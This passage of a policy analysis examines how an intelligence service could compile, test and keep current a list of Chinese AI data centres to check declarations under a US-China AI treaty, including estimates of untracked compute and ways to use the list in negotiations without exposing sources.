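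The service would also need a blind test of its searches, because even a thorough search of a small area can overlook sites. Suppose the random search suggests that the list covers 97 per cent of the computing power, but a blind test shows that such searches miss 5 per cent. If the list also omits the sites that the searches miss, its real coverage is 0.97 × 0.95, or 92 per cent. If both the list's measured coverage and the searches' detection rate were 98 per cent, real coverage would be 96 per cent. The samples would still have to be large enough to rule out real coverage below 95 per cent.

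Chip and electricity balances can't confirm such a figure. In the chip example, a 5 per cent shortfall would be 0.1 million H100e, and the service would have to know both totals to within about 4 per cent to detect it. The balances can still show that the figure is wrong. If the chips known to be in the country exceeded those at listed sites by a million H100e, or a hub district had 200 MW of unexplained steady load, the service should withdraw its 95 per cent figure until it had found the reason.

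No public list of Chinese sites has passed any of these tests. Using only the chip balance in the example, a service could conclude that it had located between two thirds and all of the country's AI computing power. Negotiators could still use that list to question a declaration, but a match between the two would not prove that the declaration was complete.

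## What the list leaves out and how much it matters

Even a complete and accurate list of unconcealed sites would leave out some of a country's AI computing power. Some of the missing computing power is in places that nobody is hiding but that a search for large AI sites would not cover. The rest belongs to owners who don't want foreigners to know about it.

### What a list of sites omits

The list probably misses small sites most often, because any search has a minimum size. Chips can also arrive in very small batches. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that traders diverted to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 per shipment. At $40,000 per chip, that is enough for about seven H100s, fewer than an ordinary eight-chip server holds. C4ADS also found restricted chips bundled into multimillion-dollar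 contracts with Chinese institutions, most of which had ties to the government and the defence industry. Such purchases may interest a foreign intelligence service even if they add little to China's total.

A list can also miss AI chips inside ordinary data centres. Cloud companies add AI servers to halls they already run, and foreign analysts may have classified those halls as ordinary computing. When the Institute for Progress published *The H20 Problem*, Nvidia was waiting to export more than 1.3 million H20 chips to companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. An H20 has about 15 per cent of an H100's maximum speed, so the order came to roughly 200,000 H100e, a tenth of China's stock at the end of 2025. Analysts can tell from such an order which companies want the chips, but not which of their halls will hold them.

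Chinese companies also rent computing power in other countries. ChinaTalk estimates this at about a million H100e, half the 2.0 million inside China. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, warned of this "leakage" in *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). According to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *Chinese Firms Bypass US Sanctions to Secure Nvidia H100 AI Compute* (2024), Chinese firms rented more than 300 servers with H100s in Brisbane, paying in cryptocurrency through middlemen. At eight chips per server, that would be about 2,400 H100s. An American list of sites in China would not include the Brisbane building, and a list of Australian sites might include it without naming the Chinese tenants.

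Chips in storage need no power or cooling, so nothing outside the building distinguishes them from other goods. The Institute for Progress reports that Huawei stockpiled chip dies (the pieces of silicon inside finished chips) and high-bandwidth memory before export controls took effect. Stored parts cannot be used to train AI models until somebody assembles and installs them, so they matter less on the day a treaty is signed than a few months later.

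Nobody outside the responsible government can count the deliberately hidden sites. Several governments have kept weapons plants secret for years, so it would be unwise to assume there are none. The other omissions, including the small sites and the stored chips, are less worrying because a government could declare them honestly and would have to lie only about the sites it was hiding.

### How much might stay untracked

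In discussing Plan A in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander first cites 98.5 per cent as the share of existing chips that governments would find, which would leave 1.5 per cent untraced. He later writes that at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips would be in licensed sites. China has only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, so 1.5 per cent of its chips would provide far less computing power than 1.5 per cent of the world's.

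The other is an estimate of what China could secretly acquire. A reader's comment under *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by the AI Futures Project, quotes the team's figure of between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power, with 80 per cent confidence. The 0.1 per cent is therefore the optimistic end of the range. It assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently but gets no unambiguous evidence of a violation.

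The median in the comment is 1.5 million H100e, which is unrelated to Alexander's 1.5 per cent. According to a reply, this median does not yet allow for the chance that somebody detects the project.

The table applies both percentages to stated totals.

| Estimate | Total | Untracked computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% of chips | China, end of 2025: 2.0 million H100e | 30,000 H100e |
| 1.5% of chips | World, end of 2025: 20 million H100e | 300,000 H100e |
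| 0.1% of computing power | World in the scenario, start of 2029: 200 million H100e | 200,000 H100e |
| 1.4% of computing power | World in the scenario, start of 2029: 200 million H100e | 2.8 million H100e |

The 200 million figure comes from the team's reply to a reader under the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario. In the same reply, the team says one branch of the scenario assumes a covert project with about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25 per cent of that total.

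If China still had a tenth of the world's computing power, hidden chips that made up 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world total would be 1 to 14 per cent of China's. The upper figure is about nine times the 1.5 per cent that Alexander allows for China.

Nobody has tested either estimate. *Additional research for Plan A* says that its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and are still substantially uncertain. Smuggling is one reason to doubt the lower figures. Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 was 290,000 H100e, about 1.5 per cent of the world's stock at the time, and its median was 3.3 per cent. But many smuggled chips may be in buildings that satellites can see. If the world's stock reaches 200 million H100e, Epoch's median would also shrink to about 0.3 per cent of it, although smuggling has presumably continued since 2025.

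### What 30,000 H100e could do

The smallest amount in the table, 30,000 H100e, is a little over a third of Epoch's estimate for Huawei's campus at Horinger and 2 or 3 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2. A cluster of this size is small by the standards of the leading companies, but it could still train a serious model.

Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and up to 16,000 H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024. At similar efficiency, 30,000 H100s could repeat the run in about five weeks and would pass the 10²⁴-operation limit in MIRI's draft treaty within a day.

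The same chips could instead run a finished model. Suppose the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) that it writes. Each token then takes about 200 billion operations. If the chips average a tenth of their maximum 16-bit speed, which is about 10¹⁴ operations per second each, the number of copies they can run is roughly:

- Tokens per second: 30,000 × 10¹⁴ ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) = 15 million
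- Copies, at 50 tokens per second each: 300,000

This is only a rough guide, because long documents and limited memory can slow the chips considerably. But if such a model could do skilled work, a hidden cluster of this size could replace a very large staff.

A project with 300,000 H100e would have about as much computing power as Colossus 1. In the scenario, 1.5 per cent of the 200 million H100e would be 3 million, more than all the AI computing power China had at the end of 2025. That is a hundred times the amount in the first row of the table, at the same percentage, because the total is for the world rather than China and because the world's stock grows.

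### Would a hidden project have enough?

The Plan A team's main reply is that a covert project would fall too far behind to matter. In the interview summarised in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said that a project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. Alexander reports the team's calculation that the hidden 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and give its owner a decisive advantage.

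One reader of the scenario was baffled that a covert project would need more than ten years to reach superintelligence, since without a pause the leading companies would get there in 2031, about a year after the pause begins. The team answered that AI research depends heavily on computing power. In the scenario, about half of the 200 million H100e goes to AI research, which is 200 times as much as the covert project has. If progress were proportional to computing power, the project would need 200 years to match one year of open research. The team's estimate is much shorter, partly because the project can copy ideas from everyone else.

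Those ideas are the weak point of the argument. Under Plan A, companies would have to publish their research, so an efficiency breakthrough would reach the covert project almost at once. In a passage about a possible breakthrough in 2031, the AI Futures Project writes that publication "would be a huge gift" to any covert projects. It proposes restricting research into better algorithms so that progress comes mostly from adding chips, which a covert project cannot copy.

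The result depends on how well those restrictions work. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, 30,000 H100e would do the work of 7.3 million after five years (30,000 × 3⁵). If they improved 1.5-fold each year, the figure would be about 230,000. One reader thinks most of the chips would fail after about five years, which would hurt a project that could not replace them. Even if half failed, the faster rate would leave the project with the equivalent of 3.6 million.

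A small project may matter more under a stricter treaty. One of the scenario's authors argues that 100,000 hidden chips would bring little advantage under Plan A, because everyone else would have far more. If other countries had shut down AI development and dismantled their chip factories, the same number of chips could put their owner ahead. The reader who had proposed the shutdown replied that a country which found a better AI under Plan A could deploy it in the huge data centres and robot industries that the plan allows. Without them, the country would have to build factories and weapons that others would notice. Both points seem right, so hidden computing power could be dangerous under either kind of treaty.

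How much a baseline list misses matters more than whether it misses anything. Missing 30,000 H100e would probably not upset the balance under Plan A for several years if algorithms improve slowly, but it could defeat MIRI's treaty within days.

### Tracking chips or finding buildings

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart doubt that governments should rely on finding buildings, and prefer to track chips and their supply chain. They argue that hidden sites may be hard to detect and that many sites can work together as one, so the size of one building may not show what its owner can do.

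So far, training across many sites has worked only on a modest scale. Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters, was trained on 20 groups of chips that exchanged compressed updates every 30 steps. A leading model would need many more groups, and nobody has shown publicly that the method works as well at that scale. Running a finished model across many sites is much easier, because separate copies hardly need to communicate.

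Counting chips also has practical advantages. Only a few companies design or manufacture them, and each chip can carry a serial number that stays with it if the owner moves it into storage or another building. A good chip register would therefore cover most of the computing power that a list of sites omits. Its main weakness is chips sold before it began, especially those that were smuggled or made in China. A search for buildings could still find data centres that use these chips, since it doesn't depend on who sold them.

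Baker and colleagues treat detecting data centres as one of several assurances, which seems the most sensible position. Before a treaty, a foreign service can look for buildings but cannot compel anyone to open a chip register. Once auditors are in the factories, the register becomes the better source for new chips. If the world's stock kept tripling each year, chips made after the deal would make up two thirds of it after one year and 89 per cent after two. If the treaty stopped production, all the chips would predate it, so searching for buildings would stay important.

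Monitoring equipment inside declared data centres cannot replace either method. Engineers have proposed devices that record traffic on network cables so that inspectors can later check samples of the work. These could help show that a known site obeys the rules, but they give no information about buildings without them. Unknown sites remain an unsolved problem, and the solution may depend more on politics than on engineering, because a government and its companies could cooperate to keep inspectors away.

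### What takes over after signature

Once a treaty is in force, other sources can cover much of what a foreign list omits.

| Missing computing power | Main check under a treaty |
|---|---|
| Small sites | Compulsory declarations and a chip register |
| AI chips in ordinary data centres | Inspections and a chip register |
| Capacity rented abroad | Declarations by the host country and cloud companies' customer records |
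| Chips in storage | Factory records and inspections of declared stores |
| Hidden sites | Whistleblowers, intelligence and gaps in the chip register |

If the government is honest, declarations can fill most of the gaps in the list, since its officials can demand records from every company in the country. Finding capacity rented abroad requires the cooperation of third countries. A treaty between the United States and China alone would not oblige a landlord in Australia or Malaysia to name its tenants, though either government could ask. Alexander expects other countries to join the arrangement in return for access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates.

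A chip register would be far more precise than the balances that an outside service can calculate. Detecting a shortfall of 1.5 per cent requires counts of the chips in the country and at declared sites that are each correct to within about 1 per cent. Auditors who checked serial numbers at factories and data centres could reach that precision for new chips, although they would still have to account for broken ones.

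Plan A would make the inspectors' work easier by moving all chips to licensed sites. If inspectors found a working AI cluster anywhere else, they would not need to find out what it was training, because its location alone would break the rules. They would still need permission to enter, and a right to inspect would be of limited value if governments were afraid to use it. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have been able to demand inspections of suspected sites since 1997, but none is known to have done so.

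Whistleblowers are most useful for finding the hidden sites. Suppose 200 people know enough to expose a covert project, and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it that year is 87 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). If fear of punishment cuts each person's chance to 0.1 per cent, the overall chance falls to 18 per cent. Legal protection, or asylum for people who flee, could make a large difference. But the calculation treats their decisions as independent, and a government would choose people it trusted and watch them closely. A reader in the Plan A discussion guessed that espionage would have an over 70 per cent chance of exposing a covert project.

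The team also expects detection to improve. In the scenario, lie detectors and private methods of checking AI work make governments very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, but negotiators today cannot count on either.

### How the list makes lying riskier

A baseline list remains useful after signature because the other government has to write its declaration without knowing which sites are on it. Suppose that government omits several obscure sites of 10,000 H100e each from its declaration. The table shows the chance that at least one of them is on the baseline list, if the list contains 5 or 20 per cent of such sites.

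| Left out of the declaration | Sites | Chance with 5% on the list | Chance with 20% on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 H100e | 3 | 14% | 49% |
| 100,000 H100e | 10 | 40% | 89% |
| 300,000 H100e | 30 | 79% | 99.9% |

A list that contains only a fifth of the obscure sites is therefore quite good at exposing large omissions, though it would miss about half of the small ones. The figures overstate the chance of detection if the sites share a feature that makes searchers overlook them all. They also don't apply to a site that a government built in secret from the start, which might have almost no chance of being on any foreign list.

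The risk of exposure may discourage cheating even if detection is far from certain. If a government would lose ten times as much from exposure as it would gain by cheating, any chance of detection above 10 per cent makes the expected loss larger than the gain. This deterrent depends on the other side being willing to respond. A government may lose very little from an omission that its officials can explain as a clerical error, so both governments should agree beforehand how they will investigate omissions and what follows if an explanation is false.

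American negotiators should wait for the declaration before asking about particular sites. If they asked earlier, Chinese officials could declare those sites and leave out the rest. Once they have the declaration, the negotiators should ask about only some of the sites they know are missing. If the corrected version adds those sites but none of the others, they have good reason to suspect that the remaining omissions are deliberate.

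## Building the capability before talks begin

Negotiators can question a declaration in this way only if their intelligence service finishes its list before the declaration arrives. Preparing the list could easily take more than a year. The service would then have to keep updating it, because companies open new AI data centres all the time.

### The Institute for Progress proposal

The Institute for Progress (IFP) explains why American intelligence agencies should prepare now. Its report responds to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI research. Devices that monitor chips work only at declared sites, so each party needs high confidence that the other has no large undeclared ones. Governments may also want a deal before the devices are ready, and intelligence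 agencies would then probably have to do much of the work of certifying compliance.

IFP wants the agencies to find out where foreign competitors have large amounts of computing power and what they use it for. It compares this to the way American intelligence tracks nuclear material in support of the IAEA. It suggests using intercepted communications, human sources, satellite and infrared images, and chip supply chain records. IFP gives no cost or timetable for this recommendation and does not say how complete the result should be.

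Outsiders cannot tell how much of this work has already begun. IFP recommends that the White House issue its orders on Chinese AI in a classified memorandum, so it might follow the advice without ever announcing it. ChinaTalk can only hope that the United States secretly keeps a credible estimate of China's computing power. The diplomacy is more visible. The United States and China have had an AI risk dialogue since September 2026, and IFP suggests using it to discuss which verification technologies each would use.

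### The order, the register and the staff

Intelligence services work on what their government asks for, so the first step is a standing requirement, a written order to keep a current list of AI data centres above a stated size in named countries. Without one, analysts would drop the work whenever something more urgent came up.

The order should name other countries as well as China. IFP reports a White House claim that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips rented in Thailand. IFP considers Kimi K3 the best current Chinese model. If the claim is right, a list of sites in China would omit the data centre where that model was trained.

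Somebody also has to be in charge, and IFP proposes that the National Security Agency, the CIA and the FBI set up a joint organisation for Chinese technology, housed in one place under common leadership. Analysts there and in other agencies would have access to all the raw intercepts and human-source reports on the subject. This would help locate data centres, because an intercepted email about "hall 3" is useful mainly to someone who can compare it with an image of the campus. But a single leak could expose more sources.

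The agencies would then need a shared register with one entry per site. Each entry should give the coordinates, the Chinese and English names, the owner, the operator and the estimated capacity, with a date and a source for every figure. It should also record who found the site first, so that statisticians can compare the teams' lists. The register should include rejected candidates too, so that analysts don't investigate the same buildings every year.

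The register should keep old figures as well as current ones. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's Horinger campus had 150 MW of IT power that February. Its November study dates the second building to May, which lowers the February estimate to 42 MW. An analyst who saw only the two totals might have concluded that Huawei had shut something down.

Staffing may be the hardest part. The service needs people who can read Chinese tenders and company registers, engineers who understand cooling and electrical equipment, image analysts, and at least one good statistician. Specialists would be hard to hire, since barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification, by what IFP calls optimistic measures. IFP recommends contracting AI specialists from private companies. They could start on the public sources without waiting months for security clearances.

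Purchased images and trade data come next. Epoch's database of chip imports, which combines customs and production figures, would be a useful starting point. The American government could add records that no research institute has. IFP wants the Commerce Department to collect chip makers' customer information in a registry, and it supports the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require AI chips to include a way to verify their location. Both measures would help mainly with future sales of American chips and would reveal little about Huawei's.

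Finally, the service needs a regular blind test and a second list from a team that does not share leads with the first. An ally could provide the second list, using different sources and working habits, but the two services would have to avoid sharing their findings too early.

### How long it would take and what it would cost

Epoch's progress gives a rough idea of the schedule. It added 86 sites to its list in about thirteen months, or between six and seven a month. At that rate, a list of 200 Chinese sites would take two and a half years, and a team three times as fast would need ten months. Hiring, a second list and a first blind test could add another eight months or so, for a total of about a year and a half from the order to a tested list. The work would take longer if Chinese sites are harder to research than American ones, or less time if the agencies already have most of them on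 file.

No budget for such a programme has been published, but the cost of its open part is fairly easy to estimate. IFP proposes $84 million a year and 184 staff for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, which is about $460,000 per person, including everything the centre buys. At that rate, 100 people would cost $46 million a year. One set of detailed images of the most suitable 5 per cent of China would add $7 million to $144 million at the prices given earlier, bringing the total to roughly $50 million to $190 million.

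The total excludes the costs of spying and the government's own satellites, which outsiders cannot estimate. It is still small compared with the industry the service would be watching. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of an AI data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so a 5 MW site would cost $190 million.

### How quickly the list goes out of date

Even the top of Epoch AI's ranking changes every few months. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) showed that Amazon's New Carlisle campus had overtaken Colossus 2 by early November 2026, but the latest edition ranks Colossus 2 first again.

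Chinese sites can grow just as suddenly. Epoch AI estimates that the VNET campus at Ulanqab grew from 38 MW in August 2025 to 221 MW in December. Alibaba's campus at Zhangbei, north-west of Beijing, doubled from 85 to 169 MW around the end of the year. Zhangbei has about 130,000 H100e, which brings the total for the Chinese campuses Epoch has estimated to about 390,000, roughly a fifth of what China probably had at the end of 2025.

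The effect of age on a whole list depends on two numbers. One is the factor *g* by which the country's computing power grows each year. The other is *s*, the share of new capacity that opens at sites not on the list. If the list was complete at first and nobody has updated it for *t* years, the share of computing power it is missing is:

Missing share = s × (1 − g⁻ᵗ)

Epoch AI finds that the amount of computing power added worldwide grows 2.5-fold each year. If that continues, the world's total stock will eventually grow at about the same rate. China's stock may grow more slowly. Epoch forecasts that Huawei alone will add nearly half to the Chinese stock in 2026, so 1.5-fold yearly growth is a cautious figure for China if the forecast is right. The table uses one half for *s*, as in SynMax's American test.

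| Age of the list | Missing if the stock grows 1.5-fold a year | Missing if it grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2% | 4% |
| 3 months | 5% | 10% |
| 6 months | 9% | 18% |
| 12 months | 17% | 30% |

If all the new capacity opened at unlisted sites, the figures in the last row would be 33 and 60 per cent. In China, even the 17 per cent would be about 500,000 H100e, equivalent to six campuses the size of Huawei's at Horinger. The list's figures for computing power would also be wrong, since many listed sites would have expanded.

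The best remedy is to list data centres during construction. Large sites take long enough to build to make this possible. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the sites Epoch tracks take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Epoch AI (2025) found that even gigawatt-scale sites can take two years or less.

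At the end of May 2026, the six largest sites in Epoch AI's dated estimates had about 3.3 million H100e between them, and none of the six had been running a year earlier. A list of working data centres from May 2025 would have missed them all, but adding building sites could have captured at least some of them. Epoch's entries for Colossus 2 and New Carlisle, for example, go back to early 2025, when both had a capacity of zero.

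Analysts can usually recognise a data centre only late in construction, once it has a roof and some cooling equipment. Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, unless the cooling or power equipment is late. A service that photographed each industrial zone once a year would have only a 41 per cent chance (150 ÷ 365) of capturing a particular building in that period. If it took images every three months, it would always capture the building at least once and have about two months to confirm the site before it opened.

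A sensible schedule would use free low-resolution images to spot new clearings and roofs, and detailed images of the main hubs every three months to identify most of the buildings. Once talks had a date, the service should photograph known sites and hubs every month. None of these images would reveal a company filling an old hall with AI chips, so analysts would have to check supplier records and intercepts just as often.

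### Depending on commercial images

A government with its own satellites could collect most of these images, but it would also want commercial ones because it could show those to other people. Its access to commercial images is less secure than the size of the market suggests. IBTimes UK's *Chinese Firms Used AI Satellites to Show Iran Exactly Where US Troops* reports that in April 2026, during the war with Iran, the Trump administration asked American companies to withhold images of the Middle East. Planet Labs restricted its images of the region dating back to 9 March, so customers lost access to some existing images.

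For about two decades until 2020, American rules also kept commercial images of Israel no sharper than 2 metres per pixel, too coarse to show the fans on a data centre's cooling units. In March 2025 the US government temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to American commercial images. An American agency would be less exposed to such restrictions than a research institute or an ally. Anyone who wants to use commercial images in talks should still buy and store them beforehand, including the archive pictures of construction.

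The supply of commercial satellite images also depends on public money. In 2022 the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, signed contracts of up to ten years with three commercial imaging companies, but the payments depend on each year's budget. If the government bought less, the companies might photograph remote parts of China less often, and analysts would have fewer old images to search.

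Sanctions can also reduce the number of suppliers. On 8 May 2026, according to IBTimes UK, the State Department sanctioned three Chinese companies for providing satellite images and analysis that helped Iran attack American forces. One of them, Chang Guang, operates its own satellites. Another, MizarVision, bought images on the open market, some from Western companies, used software to label the aircraft, radars and fuel stores in them, and published the results online.

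The MizarVision case also shows how China could compile its own baseline list. Commercial images of the United States are easy to buy, and Epoch publishes a free map of mostly American data centres, along with satellite images it commissioned. China could therefore get a fairly good list of American sites for very little money, while the United States would have to spend much more on an equally good list of Chinese ones.

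MizarVision's software looked for aircraft and radars, which have distinctive shapes. Data centres are less distinctive, so software that searches for them would make more mistakes, and someone might also cause mistakes deliberately. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) discusses such threats to the automated analysis of satellite images. People should therefore review the buildings the software rejects as well as those it flags.

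Reviewing a random sample of rejected buildings gives limited assurance. If analysts check 1,000 of them and find no data centres, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of all rejected buildings are data centres. In a country with a million large buildings, that could still mean 3,000 missed sites. Reviewers would do better to concentrate on rejected buildings with a strong power supply, and to compile the second list by a different method, such as searching grid records.

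### Using the list in talks without revealing sources

If American negotiators ask about a site missing from China's declaration, Chinese officials learn that somebody knows about it. If the site has never appeared in any public record, those officials may be able to work out which employee or computer system the information came from. The negotiators would gain one entry in the declaration and perhaps lose a source that could have revealed ten more sites.

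One solution is to find public evidence for sites that the service discovered secretly. Once analysts know where a hall is, they can often find a tender, a company notice or a commercial image that would have led to it. They should do this before the talks and record in the register which entries negotiators may mention. They should also save copies of the documents, because officials may take them offline once negotiators ask about a site.

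The detail a negotiator gives can also expose a source. An estimate that a building uses about 20 MW could come from counting its cooling units, but a figure of 12,400 chips almost certainly came from a document or an employee. Negotiators can protect sources better by rounding figures and asking about a whole district instead of one address. They should also ask about some sites that anyone could have found, so that their questions do not all point to the same source.

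The other side, allies and the legislators who have to approve the treaty can also examine openly sourced evidence without taking an intelligence service's word for it. Officials can discuss a site more freely once outsiders have published evidence of it, as US Strategic Command did with China's missile silos in 2021. Images and estimates from a group like Epoch can serve the same purpose for data centres.

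An agency would be making a mistake if it regularly gave such a group its secret discoveries to publish. The other side would start to treat independent researchers as spies, and the group's list would lose its value as a check on the agency's own list.

Some sites will have no usable public evidence. If an important one is missing from the declaration, the government has to decide whether asking about it is worth the risk of exposing the intelligence source. It should decide site by site, with advice from the people who run the source, preferably before the pressure of a final negotiating session.

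### When to rely on the list

Before a government relies on the list, someone who did not help compile it should check it against written criteria. The numbers below are judgements, and a government could reasonably choose others, but it should set its numbers before it sees the results of the check.

| Question | Acceptable answer |
|---|---|
| What does the list cover? | Every non-concealed site down to half the treaty's minimum size, on a stated date |
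| Are the entries correct? | No more than 10 false positives in a random sample of 100 entries |
| How complete is it? | The bottom of the 95 per cent range for compute coverage is above the level the treaty needs |
| Can the searchers find obscure sites? | They passed a blind test in the past year, with an outside referee |
| Do the chips add up? | The country has no unexplained surplus larger than the margin of error |
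| Is it current? | The service has photographed all known sites and hubs in the past month |
| Does it depend too much on one source? | Coverage stays high enough without any single supplier or secret source |
| Can negotiators use it? | Public evidence supports at least half of the entries |

The required coverage depends on the treaty. For a monitored build-out such as Plan A's, 80 per cent might be enough. If all new chips went to monitored sites and China's stock grew 1.5-fold a year, the unlocated fifth would shrink to 13 per cent of the total after one year and 9 per cent after two. For a strict pause on large training runs, even a list covering 95 per cent would be too incomplete to be the main safeguard. The unlocated 5 per cent of China's 2.0 million H100e would be 100,000 H100e, enough to potentially exceed the limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about three hours.

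A high coverage standard is difficult to maintain because measurements go out of date as new capacity opens. Suppose the service measures its coverage at 97 per cent, the treaty requires 95 per cent, and half of all new capacity opens at sites missing from the service's list. Without further searching, coverage would fall below 95 per cent after about five weeks if China's total capacity grew 1.5-fold a year, and after two and a half weeks if it grew 2.5-fold. The reviewers should therefore consider how quickly the service has been finding new sites as well as its latest coverage figure.

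The reviewers should also see the underlying evidence, not only a summary. The American estimates of Iraqi weapons in 2002 sounded much firmer than the images and reports behind them. For each of the largest sites on the list, the reviewers should ask what would have to be true for the entry to be wrong, and whether anyone has checked.

Failing one test need not end the talks. If the only problem is outdated information, a month of new images may be enough. If there are too many false positives, analysts will have more work to do before negotiators ask any questions. Low coverage is more serious, because the service may not be able to raise it quickly. The government could still sign, but it should insist on stronger inspection rights and put off any step it can't reverse, such as destroying chips, until inspectors have had time to search.
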